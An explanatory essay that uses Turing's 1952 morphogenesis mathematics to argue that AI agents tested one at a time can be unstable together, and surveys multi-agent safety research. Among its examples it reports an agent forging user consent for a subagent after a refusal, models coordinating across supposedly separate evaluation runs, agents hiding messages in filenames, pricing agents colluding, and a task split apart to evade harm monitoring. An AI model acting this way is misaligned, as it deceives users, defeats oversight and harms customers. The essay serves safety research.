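# Turing instability and the safety testing of many AI agents that interact

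## Stability, and how AI agents are tested today

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an explanation of how identical cells in an embryo could develop a pattern. He showed mathematically that cells that are each stable alone can become unstable once substances pass between them. A similar problem might arise with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers mostly test agents for safety one at a time, but their customers then run many of them at once in the same markets, codebases and networks. Could a deployment be unstable even if each agent in it passed its tests? If so, does Turing's mathematics describe how this happens, or is it only an analogy?

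### What "stable" means

Suppose an agent sets the price of a product in an online shop and aims to charge 20 dollars. Something knocks the price up to 21, and the agent brings it back, moving at each moment at a speed of 0.5 times the remaining gap per hour. Write $u$ for the gap. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -0.5\,u, \qquad u(t) = u(0)\,e^{-0.5t}.$$

After one hour 61 cents of the extra dollar remain, after two hours 37, after ten hours less than one. The price of 20 dollars is a *steady state*, a condition that does not change if nothing disturbs it. It is also *stable*, because the price returns to it after any small enough disturbance. ("Small enough" matters. An agent that corrects a one-dollar error sensibly may do something quite different when the price is off by a factor of ten.)

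The number −0.5 is the *eigenvalue* here, which is the growth rate of a pattern of disturbance. It is negative because this disturbance shrinks. A system with several quantities has several patterns, and finding them takes a table called the *Jacobian*. Each entry gives how fast one quantity changes after a small nudge from the steady state, either to that quantity or to another. Certain combinations of nudges keep their proportions as they grow or shrink, each at its own rate, and those rates are the eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is a complex number, the pattern oscillates, and the real part determines whether the swings get bigger. The steady state is unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. This calculation is called a *linear stability analysis*.

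Now add a second shop with an identical agent, and let each agent also follow its rival. For every dollar by which the rival's price exceeds 20, an agent pushes its own price up at 0.7 dollars per hour. With $v$ for the second shop's gap,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -0.5\,u + 0.7\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -0.5\,v + 0.7\,u.$$

If one price is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the error shrinks quickly, at a rate of −1.2. If both are too high, the rate is +0.2, and an error of one cent doubles about every three and a half hours. But a tester who nudges one agent's price while holding the other's at 20 dollars will measure the same stable rate of −0.5 as before, whichever agent is nudged.

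*Loop gain* is another way to check stability. It is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance, and the disturbance grows if that factor exceeds one. If one shop's price is held a dollar too high, the rival's price settles 1.4 dollars too high (0.7 divided by 0.5). The first agent would respond to that by setting its own price 1.96 dollars too high, so the loop gain is 1.96 and the pair is unstable. If the agents followed each other at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the loop gain would be 0.36 and the pair would be stable.

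Unlike these shops, Turing's cells interact through *diffusive coupling*, an exchange that depends only on the differences between them and by itself evens those differences out, as a pipe between two water tanks levels the water. Suppose each agent moved its price towards its rival's at a speed proportional to the difference between them, $d(v-u)$. The eigenvalues would be −0.5 and −0.5 − 2*d*, which are both negative for any positive *d*. With a single quantity per agent, diffusive coupling cannot make stable agents unstable. Turing showed that it can cause instability when each cell contains two substances that spread at different rates.

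### What a per-agent evaluation covers

A per-agent evaluation is a safety test of one AI agent on its own, with no other adapting agents in its environment. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, published when the model is released.) Its broadest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, using about 2,100 mostly human-written scenario descriptions. In each session, an investigator model probes the model under study. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, introduces tools and makes up their results. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the model under study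 works with real tools on an isolated computer, occasionally with copies of Anthropic's own codebases. A separate judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or bypassing a step that needs human approval. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

Much of the environment stays fixed during such a session. The investigator sets the prices, nobody else commits code to the isolated copy of the codebase, and no crowd of agents raises the load on a service by making the same decision at once. The investigator also plays any other agents, which Anthropic lists among the audit's blind spots because it "may not reproduce realistic multi-agent dynamics". The isolation is not perfect, since the investigator adapts to what the model does. But it adapts in order to find bad behaviour, while a crowd of agents would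 be responding in the course of their own jobs.

In the pricing example, a test of this kind can find the −0.5. It could in principle also find the 0.7, if someone varied the rival's price and recorded how strongly the agent responded. But the audit is designed to score how bad a transcript is, and an agent that responds a little too strongly to its rival's price has done nothing bad in any transcript.

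Outside evaluators do not currently fill the gap. METR (2026), which tests models for several developers, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

Developers have been criticised for testing their AI systems in isolation since at least 2025, when Hammond, Chan and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long taxonomy of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. The criticism still largely held in August 2026. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. The Fable 5.1 card, published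 six days later, has a multi-agent part, but it is in the capabilities chapter and covers how well a team of agents performs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports broader alignment testing, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but does not list tests of groups of agents. This may be changing, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card for the next version, has a part headed "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment tests.

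### How deployed agents affect one another

A coupled deployment is one in which many agents' actions change what the others see, through messages or a shared environment. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a subagent (an agent that another agent has started and given a subtask) had refused to post a code review because, it said, a fellow agent's message was not the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction worded as if the user had typed it. A safeguard blocked the command, but what the second subagent was about to do depended on the first one's refusal and on how Fable 5.1 reacted to it.

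Agents also affect each other through things they share. An agent that changes a file in a common codebase changes what the next agent reads, and Anderson worries that a single bad feature in an AI company's main code repository could push many agents into misbehaving together. Agents in a market affect each other through posted prices, and agents in a queue do so through delay. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed jobs for a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

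Common memory is the least visible channel, since agents can couple through it without running at the same time. Anderson recounts that during a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents left each other messages in the filenames of a package manager they had broken into. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its own tests, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, which were supposed to be separate.

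Running many copies of the same model does not in itself couple them, although their similar behavior can be mistaken for coupling. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents at once on building a game, 18 of them created a code branch with exactly the same name. The agents didn't need to influence each other to do this, because their choices had a common cause. In the same way, a thousand agents can all fail in the same minute even if the loop gain is zero.

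Some AI agents are already coupled. By August 2025, companies were selling products that run several copies of a model on one task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cited Grok 4 Heavy, Claude Research and Claude Code's subagents. But Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy". Agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and reply. They have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear chain of command. Anthropic also thinks it plausible that exchanges between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes agents' exchanges go well.

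### Two claims that need different evidence

The *general claim* is that parts that are each stable alone can be unstable together, by whatever mechanism. The two shops are one example, which is enough to prove that this can happen. It is still unknown how often real deployments have a loop gain above one, and finding out requires measurement.

Much of the current evidence concerns a related idea, that good behaviour in each agent does not guarantee good behaviour in the group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single models on 12 tasks set in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. This finding supports that idea, but it involves no steady state or growth rate, so it can't show whether the teams were unstable.

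The *specific claim*, that deployments of AI agents can lose stability by Turing's own mechanism, requires much more evidence than the general claim. Someone would have to identify a steady state in a deployment and at least two quantities at each agent or site that affect one another. They would also have to show that these quantities pass between sites in proportion to the difference in their levels, that they spread at unequal rates, and that the steady state is stable without the exchange and unstable with it. The evidence from the flooded queue falls far short of this. Anthropic gives the totals for the run, which are consistent with a runaway loop (delays prompt more requests, which cause more delays) but equally consistent with agents that polled at a high, constant rate from the start. Even a proven runaway loop would be ordinary congestion and would support only the general claim.

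In the two-shop example, the fix is to make the agents respond less to each other. But making one of the quantities spread faster can trigger a Turing instability, so an operator who gives agents more shared information to even things out could make the problem worse.

There are four positions on what this means for testing. The first is that the warning applies to AI agents, because passing tests individually is no evidence that they will be stable together. The second is that the analogy is too loose, since agents are not cells and their messages are not diffusing chemicals. The third, which control engineers have long used, is to certify each part separately, provided that each stays within a limit on how strongly it responds to the others. The fourth is that developers should test whole deployments directly.

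### Unstable and unsafe

None of the four can equate stability with safety. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Anthropic did not change a price to see whether it would return to its earlier level, so the experiment did not test stability in the strict sense. But a cartel whose members promptly match every deviation is very stable, and its customers overpay for as long as it lasts. Hammond and colleagues accordingly classify collusion as a type of failure, and destabilising dynamics as one of the factors that can lead to failures.

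Instability can also be harmless or even useful. Turing's theory of development depends on it, because an embryo that stayed uniform would never grow a limb. A group of agents that starts out uniform may likewise do better by splitting into different roles. When Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt to look for security flaws in open-source software, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Nobody checked whether the uniform starting point was an unstable steady state in the mathematical sense, but if it was, the software's maintainers have no reason to object to that instability.

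## Turing's proof that stable cells can be unstable together

*The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Turing, 1952) tries to explain how an embryo acquires its shape. An early embryo is nearly a perfect sphere, and a perfect sphere changed only by chemical reactions and diffusion would stay a sphere, so it could never develop into an animal such as a horse. Turing's answer was that real embryos always have small irregularities, which grow if the uniform state is unstable. He proposed that diffusion can make that state unstable, even though diffusion on its own evens out chemical concentrations. *Complexity and self-organization in Turing* (Petitot, 2015) calls this idea "to some extent paradoxical", because it means that two stabilising processes can together produce instability.

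### The two cells

Turing's example has two identical cells, each containing two substances, X and Y. Reactions inside a cell change the concentrations at the rates

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 5X - 6Y + 1, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = 6X - 7Y + 1.$$

X speeds up the production of both substances and Y slows down both, so biologists would call X an activator and Y an inhibitor. Turing made up reactions that give these rates. For instance, X catalyses its own formation at a rate of 11X and turns into Y at a rate of 6X, which leaves a net gain of 5X. He chose the reactions to make the arithmetic easy and warned that they were not the ones most likely to cause instability in nature.

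When both concentrations equal 1, both rates are zero, so this is a steady state. The Jacobian of an isolated cell is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -6 \\ 6 & -7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two table add up to its *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries, here −2) and multiply to its *determinant* (here 5 × (−7) − (−6) × 6 = 1). Both eigenvalues are therefore −1, so the cell is stable.

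If someone adds 0.01 to X and leaves Y alone, the excess of X follows $0.01(1+6t)e^{-t}$, which climbs to about 0.026 before it fades. The extra X first produces more X, but it also produces Y, which builds up and drives both concentrations back down. The cell is stable only because the Y that X produces stays in the cell.

Now let the substances pass between the cells. For each unit of difference in concentration, X crosses at a rate of 0.5 and Y at a rate of 4.5. Nothing crosses while the contents are the same, so the old steady state is still a steady state. Turing displaced it slightly, to 1.06 and 1.02 (X and Y) in the first cell and 0.94 and 0.98 in the second. In the first cell the rates are then:

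| First cell | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the steady state | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Production by reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Flow to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net rate of change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The second cell has the same rates with the signs reversed. Each net rate is twice the excess, so the displacement keeps its proportions and grows at a rate of 2, doubling about every 0.35 time units.

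An isolated cell with the same excess would also have gained X at first, from 0.06 to about 0.11, but its Y would have risen faster and brought everything back to normal. In the joined pair, most of the new Y (0.18 out of 0.22) leaks into the second cell, so the first cell keeps its extra X but loses most of the Y that would have reduced it. The second cell is already short of X, and the added Y lowers its X further.

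The eigenvalues confirm this. Write $p$ and $q$ for the differences between the two cells in X and in Y. Whatever crosses the wall leaves one side and arrives on the other, so exchange shrinks a difference at twice the exchange rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (5-1)\,p - 6q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 6p - (7+9)\,q.$$

The trace is −12 and the determinant is −28, which gives eigenvalues of +2 and −14. Turing's displaced values lie on the growing pattern, in which the difference in X is three times the difference in Y. Almost any other small displacement contains some of this pattern and eventually grows too. The pair has two more eigenvalues, for displacements that are the same in both cells. Exchange does not affect these displacements, so their eigenvalues are the isolated cell's −1 and −1, the only two that testing a cell alone can reveal.

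### An instability that sets in gradually

Turing saw that it was artificial to start from an unstable steady state. Systems tend to leave such states, so they are rarely found in one unless somebody has put them there. It is more natural for a stable state to become unstable. He pictured a mouse climbing a rod that hangs from a point just above its centre of gravity. When the mouse reaches a certain height, the rod starts to swing over.

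His chemical version of the mouse is an adjustable number $I$, for instability. The exchange rates stay at 0.5 and 4.5, and the Jacobian of each cell becomes

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3+I & -6 \\ 6 & I-9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an isolated cell, the trace is $2I-6$ and the determinant is $(I-3)^2$, so both eigenvalues are $I-3$. For the difference between joined cells, exchange subtracts 1 from the top left entry and 9 from the bottom right. The trace is then $2I-16$ and the determinant is $I(I-16)$, so the eigenvalues are $I$ and $I-16$. The original example is the case $I=2$.

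A cell alone is stable when $I$ is below 3, but the pair is stable only when $I$ is below 0, so for any $I$ between 0 and 3 each cell passes its test alone and the pair fails. Testing the cells more precisely would not help. At $I=0.1$, an isolated cell returns to its steady state at a rate of −2.9, nearly three times as fast as in the original example, yet the pair is unstable.

(The paper prints the last coefficient as $9+I$ where the calculation needs $9-I$, and the 1990 reprint of Turing's paper has the same slip. With the printed sign, $I=2$ would give 6X − 11Y instead of 6X − 7Y, and each cell would be unstable even alone. The constant terms are off as well. They have to be $3-I$ in both equations if the steady state is to stay at 1. None of this affects the argument.)

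When $I$ rises gradually, the timing of a test matters. A pair that is stable at $I=-0.5$ becomes unstable once $I$ passes zero. Turing found that, during a slow rise, early random disturbances die away because the system is still stable, and late ones have less time to grow. The outcome therefore depends on the disturbances present around the time $I$ crosses zero. He wrote that examining the organism just after the crossing might settle how it will develop, but that an earlier examination "could never do so".

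### Any two quantities on any network

Two cells can differ in only one way, with one above the steady state and the other below. A larger group can differ in many patterns, and exchange evens out some faster than others. The network's *Laplacian* determines these patterns and their relative rates. It is a table with one row and one column for each cell. Each diagonal entry is the number of links that cell has, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if the two cells are linked and 0 if not. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (Caravelli, 2025) uses this convention, but some authors use the opposite sign.

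Each eigenvalue $L$ of the Laplacian corresponds to one pattern of displacements across the network and measures how strongly exchange evens it out. For two linked cells, $L$ is 0 for the pattern in which both are displaced alike and 2 for the pattern in which they are displaced in opposite directions. In any connected network, $L$ is 0 only for the uniform pattern and positive for all the others.

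Suppose that all the cells are identical, with Jacobian entries $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the exchange rates of the two quantities, and let $D$ be the table with $\mu$ and $\nu$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The patterns then don't mix. Each one grows or shrinks according to its own small matrix,

$$J - LD = \begin{pmatrix} a-\mu L & b \\ c & d-\nu L \end{pmatrix}.$$

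For $L=0$ this is $J$, so testing one cell alone amounts to testing the uniform pattern. A group of a hundred cells has ninety-nine other patterns that the test does not check.

The conditions for a Turing instability follow in a few lines. A cell is stable alone if the trace is negative and the determinant positive:

$$a + d < 0, \qquad ad - bc > 0.$$

Exchange only makes the trace more negative, so the determinant of $J-LD$ is the one thing that can go wrong. It equals

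$$\mu\nu L^2 - (\nu a + \mu d)\,L + (ad-bc),$$

which dips below zero for some positive $L$ only if

$$\nu a + \mu d > 0, \qquad (\nu a + \mu d)^2 > 4\mu\nu\,(ad-bc).$$

A lot is packed into these four inequalities. One quantity must amplify itself and the other must damp itself, with the damping stronger overall. They must affect each other in opposite directions, so that $b$ and $c$ have opposite signs. The self-amplifying quantity must spread more slowly, and by a sufficient margin. Finally, the network must have an eigenvalue in the range of $L$ where the determinant is negative. (How often real systems satisfy all this is a separate matter, and an important one for anybody who thinks the analogy with AI agents too loose.)

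If the two exchange rates are equal, the instability disappears. When $\mu=\nu=m$, exchange subtracts $mL$ from every eigenvalue of the isolated cell, so stable cells become more stable. Setting both rates to 0.5 in Turing's pair changes the eigenvalues from +2 and −14 to −2 and −2. Diffusive coupling could not destabilise the two shops for the same reason, because each had only a single quantity.

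How unequal do the rates have to be? A page from ESPCI (2023), a Paris engineering school, quotes two textbooks. Rebecca Hoyle's has the inhibitor diffusing "much faster" than the activator, while J. D. Murray's requires only that the rates differ and that certain other conditions hold. For Turing's numbers at $I=2$ the conditions reduce to a ratio $\nu/\mu$ above 49/25, or 1.96. So a mere difference is not enough, but neither does the inhibitor have to be ten times faster. For other values of $I$ the smallest ratio works out as $\left(\frac{9-I}{3+I}\right)^2$:

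| $I$ | Eigenvalue of a cell alone | Larger eigenvalue of the difference in a pair | Smallest ratio $\nu/\mu$ for instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −1 | 25 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | 1.96 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 1.40 |

The closer each cell is to being unstable alone, the smaller the inequality needed to make the group unstable. Turing's ratio is 9, which is why his pair becomes unstable exactly at $I=0$.

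Exceeding the smallest ratio doesn't guarantee that a particular pair is unstable. The pair has only one nonzero eigenvalue, $L=2$, so its stability depends on how fast the activator X and the inhibitor Y each cross, not just on the ratio of the two rates. If X crosses at 0.5, Y has to cross at more than 1.0, a ratio above 2, for the pair to be unstable. If Y crosses at 4.5 but X crosses at 1.4, the pair is stable, although the ratio is still above 3.

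Turing also constructed a more plausible set of reactions, for a ring of 20 cells, in which X spreads only twice as fast as Y. Here the roles are swapped, with Y amplifying itself and X damping itself. Petitot calculates that an isolated cell has eigenvalues of $-\frac14(1\pm i)$, so it returns to its steady state in a damped oscillation. The spreading ratio of two is exactly the threshold for instability in that system.

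### Group size and layout

With Turing's original numbers, the determinant of $J-LD$ is $2.25L^2-19L+1$. It is negative for $L$ between about 0.053 and 8.39, and any network with an eigenvalue in that range is unstable.

In a fully connected group of $N$ cells, every pattern except the uniform one has $L=N$. If each link has the same strength as in Turing's pair, groups of two to eight cells are therefore unstable and groups of nine or more are stable. The growth rate falls from 2 for a pair to about 0.17 for eight cells and −0.26 for nine. In a large, densely linked group, even the slow substance has so many links out of each cell that it evens out before it can build up.

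It would be rash to conclude that large groups are safe. The result depends on each new cell bringing new links at full strength. If each cell instead has a fixed total capacity for exchange, which it divides among its neighbours, $L$ becomes $N/(N-1)$. That lies between 1 and 2 for every group size, and all the groups are unstable. Layout matters as much as size, as nine cells show:

| Nine cells | Links | Values of $L$ above zero | Fastest rate among the non-uniform patterns |
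|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 36 | 9 | −0.26 |
| Every pair but one linked | 35 | 7 and 9 | +0.58 |
| One central cell linked to the other eight | 8 | 1 and 9 | +1.79 |
| Ring | 9 | 0.47 to 3.88 | +1.98 |

Removing one of the 36 links destabilises the fully connected group. The two cells that lost their link drift apart, one up and one down, and their effects on the other seven cancel. In the star-shaped group, the outer cells drift apart from one another, but their flows into the central cell cancel, so an observer watching only that cell would at first see no change.

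Testing one group of cells therefore doesn't show whether a larger group, or the same group wired differently, is stable. Testing eight fully connected cells would have ruled out a design that works with nine, and testing nine would have missed that the design fails when one link goes down.

All of this relies on the cells being identical. If they differ, the patterns mix, and one has to compute the eigenvalues of the whole system at once (200 of them for a hundred cells with two quantities each). A computer can do this easily, but only if someone knows the Jacobian of every cell.

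### Large networks

Turing analyzed pairs and rings of cells, as well as continuous tissue. Othmer and Scriven extended the analysis to networks in 1971. According to *Turing patterns in network-organized activator-inhibitor systems* (Nakao and Mikhailov, 2010), Othmer and Scriven noticed that the eigenvectors of a network's Laplacian play the same role as waves of different lengths in continuous tissue. They worked out only regular lattices. Later authors added small networks of chemical reactors, and Nakao and Mikhailov were the first to study large random networks systematically.

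The paper's main example is a model of predators and prey that live in separate habitats and migrate along the links between them. The prey is the activator and the predator is the inhibitor. The formula for the threshold is the same as in a continuous medium. For this model it gives a ratio of about 15.5, much higher than Turing's 1.96.

On a network, the instability splits the habitats into a group rich in prey and a group poor in it, rather than forming regular stripes or spots, and at the start only some habitats take part. On random networks where the number of links varies widely, each pattern appears mainly on nodes with about $L$ links, where $L$ differs from pattern to pattern. In a network of 200 habitats with ten links each on average, the first pattern to grow had $L=25.3$ when the prey migrated slowly, and it affected the hubs. When the prey migrated about seven times as fast,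 it had $L=3.62$ and affected habitats with few links. By the same rule of thumb, Turing's band would put cells with up to about eight links at risk, but not the hubs. A tester who sampled only the best-connected members of such a network could easily miss the ones that were diverging.

Nakao and Mikhailov also followed the growth beyond its early stage, where the linear analysis no longer applies. Dawes (2015), in *After 1952*, points out that Turing's paper is essentially linear throughout. Turing did write an equation of the form $dz/dt = pz - kz^3$ for this later growth, where $z$ is the size of the pattern and $p$ is the growth rate. If $k$ is positive, the pattern stops growing at size $\sqrt{p/k}$, which is small just past the threshold. If $k$ is negative, the pattern grows faster than exponentially until some effect that the equation leaves out halts it. Turing called this "catastrophic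 instability".

The predator–prey networks changed more abruptly. When Nakao and Mikhailov slowly raised the ratio of migration rates in a simulation, the pattern jumped to a large size at the threshold. When they lowered the ratio again, the pattern persisted below the threshold, shrinking in many small steps, and part of it remained at a ratio of 12.8. Between 12.8 and 15.5, the uniform state and several patterns are all stable, and the network's history determines which one it is in. A network can therefore pass a linear stability analysis, with every eigenvalue negative, and a large enough disturbance could still push it into a pattern from which it does not return.

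Systems with three interacting quantities can have an instability in which non-uniform patterns oscillate as they grow, which is impossible with only two. Hata, Nakao and Mikhailov (2014), in *Dispersal-induced destabilization of metapopulations and oscillatory Turing patterns in ecological networks*, found this instability in models of all three food webs in which three species can coexist in a steady state. They started with equal mobilities and raised that of one prey species until the steady state became unstable. Far beyond this threshold, a species could die out in two of the models. In one of them, the top predator died out after a period of oscillation, although every habitat would have been stable in isolation.

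### One shared substance

In the examples so far, at least two quantities travel between the cells. When AI agents affect one another through a queue or a price list, most of each agent's state stays private and only the shared quantity passes between them. Turing's cells can model this case too, if X can't cross the wall between cells. The determinant becomes $1-5\nu L$, and the group is unstable whenever $\nu L$ exceeds 0.2. With Y crossing at Turing's rate of 4.5, differences between cells grow at a rate of 3.1 in a pair, 4.3 in a fully connected group of nine and 4.9 in one of a hundred. Large groups are no longer stable, because their stability depended on X leaking out of each cell.

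The limit of this sequence is 5, the rate at which a deviation in X grows when Y doesn't restrain it. Suppose that Y mixes instantly, so that all the cells share one pool, and that the pool responds to the average amount of X. A single cell with its own pool is stable, with a growth rate of −1, but two cells that share a pool are unstable. If one has slightly too much X and the other has too little by the same amount, the average is unchanged and the pool doesn't respond, so the deviation in each cell grows at a rate of 5.

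*Turing Instability in Reaction-Diffusion Systems with a Single Diffuser* (Miyazako, Hori and Hara, 2013) works out the theory of this arrangement for bacteria that communicate through one diffusing molecule. It uses the language of control engineering and describes the bacteria as "a multi-agent dynamical system" of identical agents. Each agent has one input, the net inflow of the shared substance, and one output, the local concentration of that substance. Its internal dynamics can have any complexity. This is the closest formal match in this literature to agents joined only by a shared environment.

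Whether a group is unstable can be determined by tracking an agent's eigenvalues as the coupling strength (the exchange rate times $L$) rises from zero to infinity. At zero, they are the eigenvalues of the isolated agent. As the coupling strength approaches infinity, one eigenvalue goes to minus infinity, and the others approach the eigenvalues of the agent's private part alone, with the shared substance held constant. In Turing's example, the remaining eigenvalue rises from −1 toward 5. The group is unstable if one of its patterns has a coupling strength at which an eigenvalue has a positive real part.

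Miyazako and colleagues proved that with one private and one shared quantity, the instability is always strongest for the finest pattern available. In a continuous tissue that means infinitely fine stripes, which they dismissed as biologically implausible. An earlier proposal, from 2012, for a gene circuit with a single diffusing molecule had this defect. The objection has less force for a network of separate agents, where the finest pattern has neighbours moving in opposite directions. Turing had also listed this case, in which alternate cells end up alike on a ring with an even number of cells.

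With two private quantities and one shared one, an instability at a definite, finite scale becomes possible, and it provably always oscillates. For example, in simulations of three chemicals, only one of which spreads, small ripples developed into an oscillating pattern when a reaction rate was 0.062 but died out when it was 0.055.

In the case that developed the pattern, the agent is stable in isolation, and its private part is stable when the shared substance is held constant. With Turing's two quantities, a tester who held the shared one constant would be warned by seeing the private one grow uncontrollably. With three quantities, agents can pass both tests and still be unstable as a group, because the instability occurs at intermediate coupling strengths, which neither test covers.

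## The case that the warning carries over to AI deployments

Inferring that a deployment is stable because each agent is stable relies on a general rule about parts and wholes, which one counterexample is enough to refute. Turing's pair of cells is a counterexample, and so are the two shops. This argument for heeding Turing's warning doesn't require AI agents to resemble cells. To keep the conclusion that the deployment is stable, one has to add a premise about the coupling, for example that the agents hardly respond to each other. A per-agent evaluation doesn't establish that premise, because it contains no other agents that adapt. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who uses per-agent evaluation to argue that a deployment is stable.

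People rely on many inferences that have counterexamples, such as the inference that a car will run because its parts all passed inspection. That one is usually right because the car's engineers designed the parts to work together and have driven the assembled car. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a set of agents that different companies have put into one market.

If an agent passes when tested alone, that is some evidence that it will be safe among others. The two shops would have been stable together if each had corrected its own prices at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, so an agent that passes by a wide margin is safer to pair with another agent than one that barely passes. But a strong enough coupling can overwhelm any rate of self-correction, so a tester who knows only that rate can't tell whether the pair is stable.

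Some published guidance already assigns the burden this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle on "multi-agent stability", meaning resilience to failures that arise from interaction between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades. Under this principle, those who deploy agents should test for such behaviours "even if agents have been individually evaluated as safe for deployment". Developers should set the rules by which agents delegate and share context, and work out how errors could spread. Testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure is a shared responsibility, so in practice it may not get done.

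### Turing's theorem in writing about AI agents

Nobody seems to have published Turing's theorem itself as an argument about AI agents. A 2004 paper by mathematical biologists, *On Persistence and Stability of some Biological Systems with Cross Diffusion*, came fairly close, though it is not about safety. (Cross diffusion means that a difference in one quantity makes another quantity move.) One section discusses Sato and Crutchfield's equations for two agents that learn from rewards. Sato and Crutchfield had shown that such agents end up in a game with each other even if they interact only through their environment.

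*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in the safety literature to stating this warning in words. It proposes a boundary beyond which the behaviour of interacting language models becomes unstable "even if every individual model remains aligned". The boundary would depend on who communicates with whom, how far the agents' reasoning is hidden, and how far their goals have drifted apart. The paper suggests measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half of the agents, but it gives no equations for calculating the boundary and leaves the experiments to later work. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar point with the example of agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone but may form them in certain communication networks.

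In a chapter of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a system that changes over time and may never reach an equilibrium, whereas game theorists usually look for equilibria and ask whether they are good ones. If the agents are fixed, only their actions and the environment change. If the agents learn, their strategies change too, and the settings of the learning method, such as how large a step to take after each result, help determine whether the group settles down.

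Its clearest example is Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. A single Q-learner has been proven to reach the best possible strategy under modest conditions. But when several Q-learners with partly conflicting interests share an environment, they can keep adapting to one another in cycles and never settle. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence than a passed test, yet this one stopped applying once the environment contained other learners.

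Cycles that are harmless in themselves can still ruin something that depends on an equilibrium. The chapter cites a 2024 result on automated bidding in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists like these auctions because bidding one's true value is the best strategy, but automated bids can fail to converge to the true values. Chaos is also possible, and in some mathematical models of learning it becomes the norm as the number of agents increases. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems, and they acknowledge that most of the research concerns small, abstract games with simple learners. In one of their few examples with modern models, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 process each other's output in a loop, which can be stable or unstable depending on the initial input.

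The best-known real case cited is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. According to later studies, high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. This is evidence of a feedback loop among automated traders, although nobody had first shown that each trader was stable on its own.

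### Related claims that are not about stability

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace the problem to how developers train and test AI. The standard mathematical setting for a single agent fixes in advance how the world responds to each action. After deployment, other people and programs notice what the agent does and change their own behaviour, so the world's response comes to depend on the agent's strategy. A benchmark never adapts to the agent in this way. Good performance after deployment is "an equilibrium property of the coupled system", which no test of one agent against fixed data can establish.

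Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical evening in 2027. Three restaurant-booking systems make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users, the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the false demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has done its job. Trivedi and colleagues also predict that the problem grows with capability, because an agent that exploits a regularity more aggressively gives everyone else a stronger reason to change it.

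This is a strong argument for shifting the burden of proof, but much of the paper's warning is about a different failure from Turing's, in which society settles into a bad equilibrium and cannot leave. A linear stability analysis would correctly find that equilibrium stable.

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the broadest claim, that safety often does not compose. A group may lack a property that all its members have, or have one that none of them has. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which are each corrigible (willing to accept correction or shutdown) can be incorrigible together. His real-world example is a cyberespionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had given those to other Claude agents. Monitoring for harmful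 tasks missed them because the harm lay in the combination. But this did not require any agent to react to another, so it could happen even if the loop gain were zero.

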